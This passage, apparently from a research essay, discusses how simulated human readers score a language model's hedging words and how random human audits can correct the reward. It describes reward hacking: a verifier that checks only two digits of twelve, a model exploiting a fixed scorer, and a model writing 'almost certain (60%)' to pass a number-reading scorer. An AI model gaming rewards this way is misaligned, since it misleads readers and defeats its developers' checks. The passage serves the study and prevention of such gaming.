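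A panel of models may also disagree too little. Belem and colleagues found that each model's readings varied much less than people's. In Kucharski's quiz, people's readings of "realistic possibility" varied enough to add 0.04 to a Brier loss averaged over people. If a simulated reader gives the same number every time, that spread adds almost nothing to the loss, so the speaker has no reason to avoid the phrase.

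Fresh human readings can correct both kinds of error, but it matters how the developer uses them. Suppose people read 10% of the texts and their losses simply replace the simulated reader's. In the three-word example, this moves the effective reading of "possible" only from 50% to 48.5%. A better method is to use the checked texts to estimate the simulated reader's error. If people check a random fraction f of the texts, the loss for each checked text should be

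simulated loss + (human loss − simulated loss)/f,

while unchecked texts keep their simulated loss. The average then equals the human loss exactly. If the event happens after the speaker says "possible", the simulated loss is 0.25 and the human loss is 0.4225. With 10% of texts checked, a checked text gets a loss of 1.975 and the others get 0.25, which averages to 0.4225. The drawback is noise, because a few texts carry very large corrections. The model must also be unable to tell which texts people will check.

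*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies corrections based on audits, in theory and in an experiment with an artificial task. The flawed verifier in that experiment checks only the last two digits of a twelve-digit answer, so a model can earn the full reward with the other ten digits wrong. The task involves no human readers or probability words. *LongWriter-Zero* proposes periodic human audits for prose but does not test them.

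A developer can also choose the words without a simulated reader. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) matches a model's confidence to hedging phrases using average human readings from a published review of earlier studies. Because this mapping is fixed, the model can't exploit it, but the mapping also doesn't account for context.

Printing a number beside each word helped Wintle and colleagues' human readers. It also gives a simulated reader the same number, which removes most of the mismatch between the simulated reader and the human ones. But if the simulated reader relies on the number alone, the reward doesn't stop the model from writing "almost certain (60%)", which will mislead a person who remembers only the words. A scorer could prevent this by showing one reader the sentence without the number and another the number without the word, then penalizing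 the errors of both.
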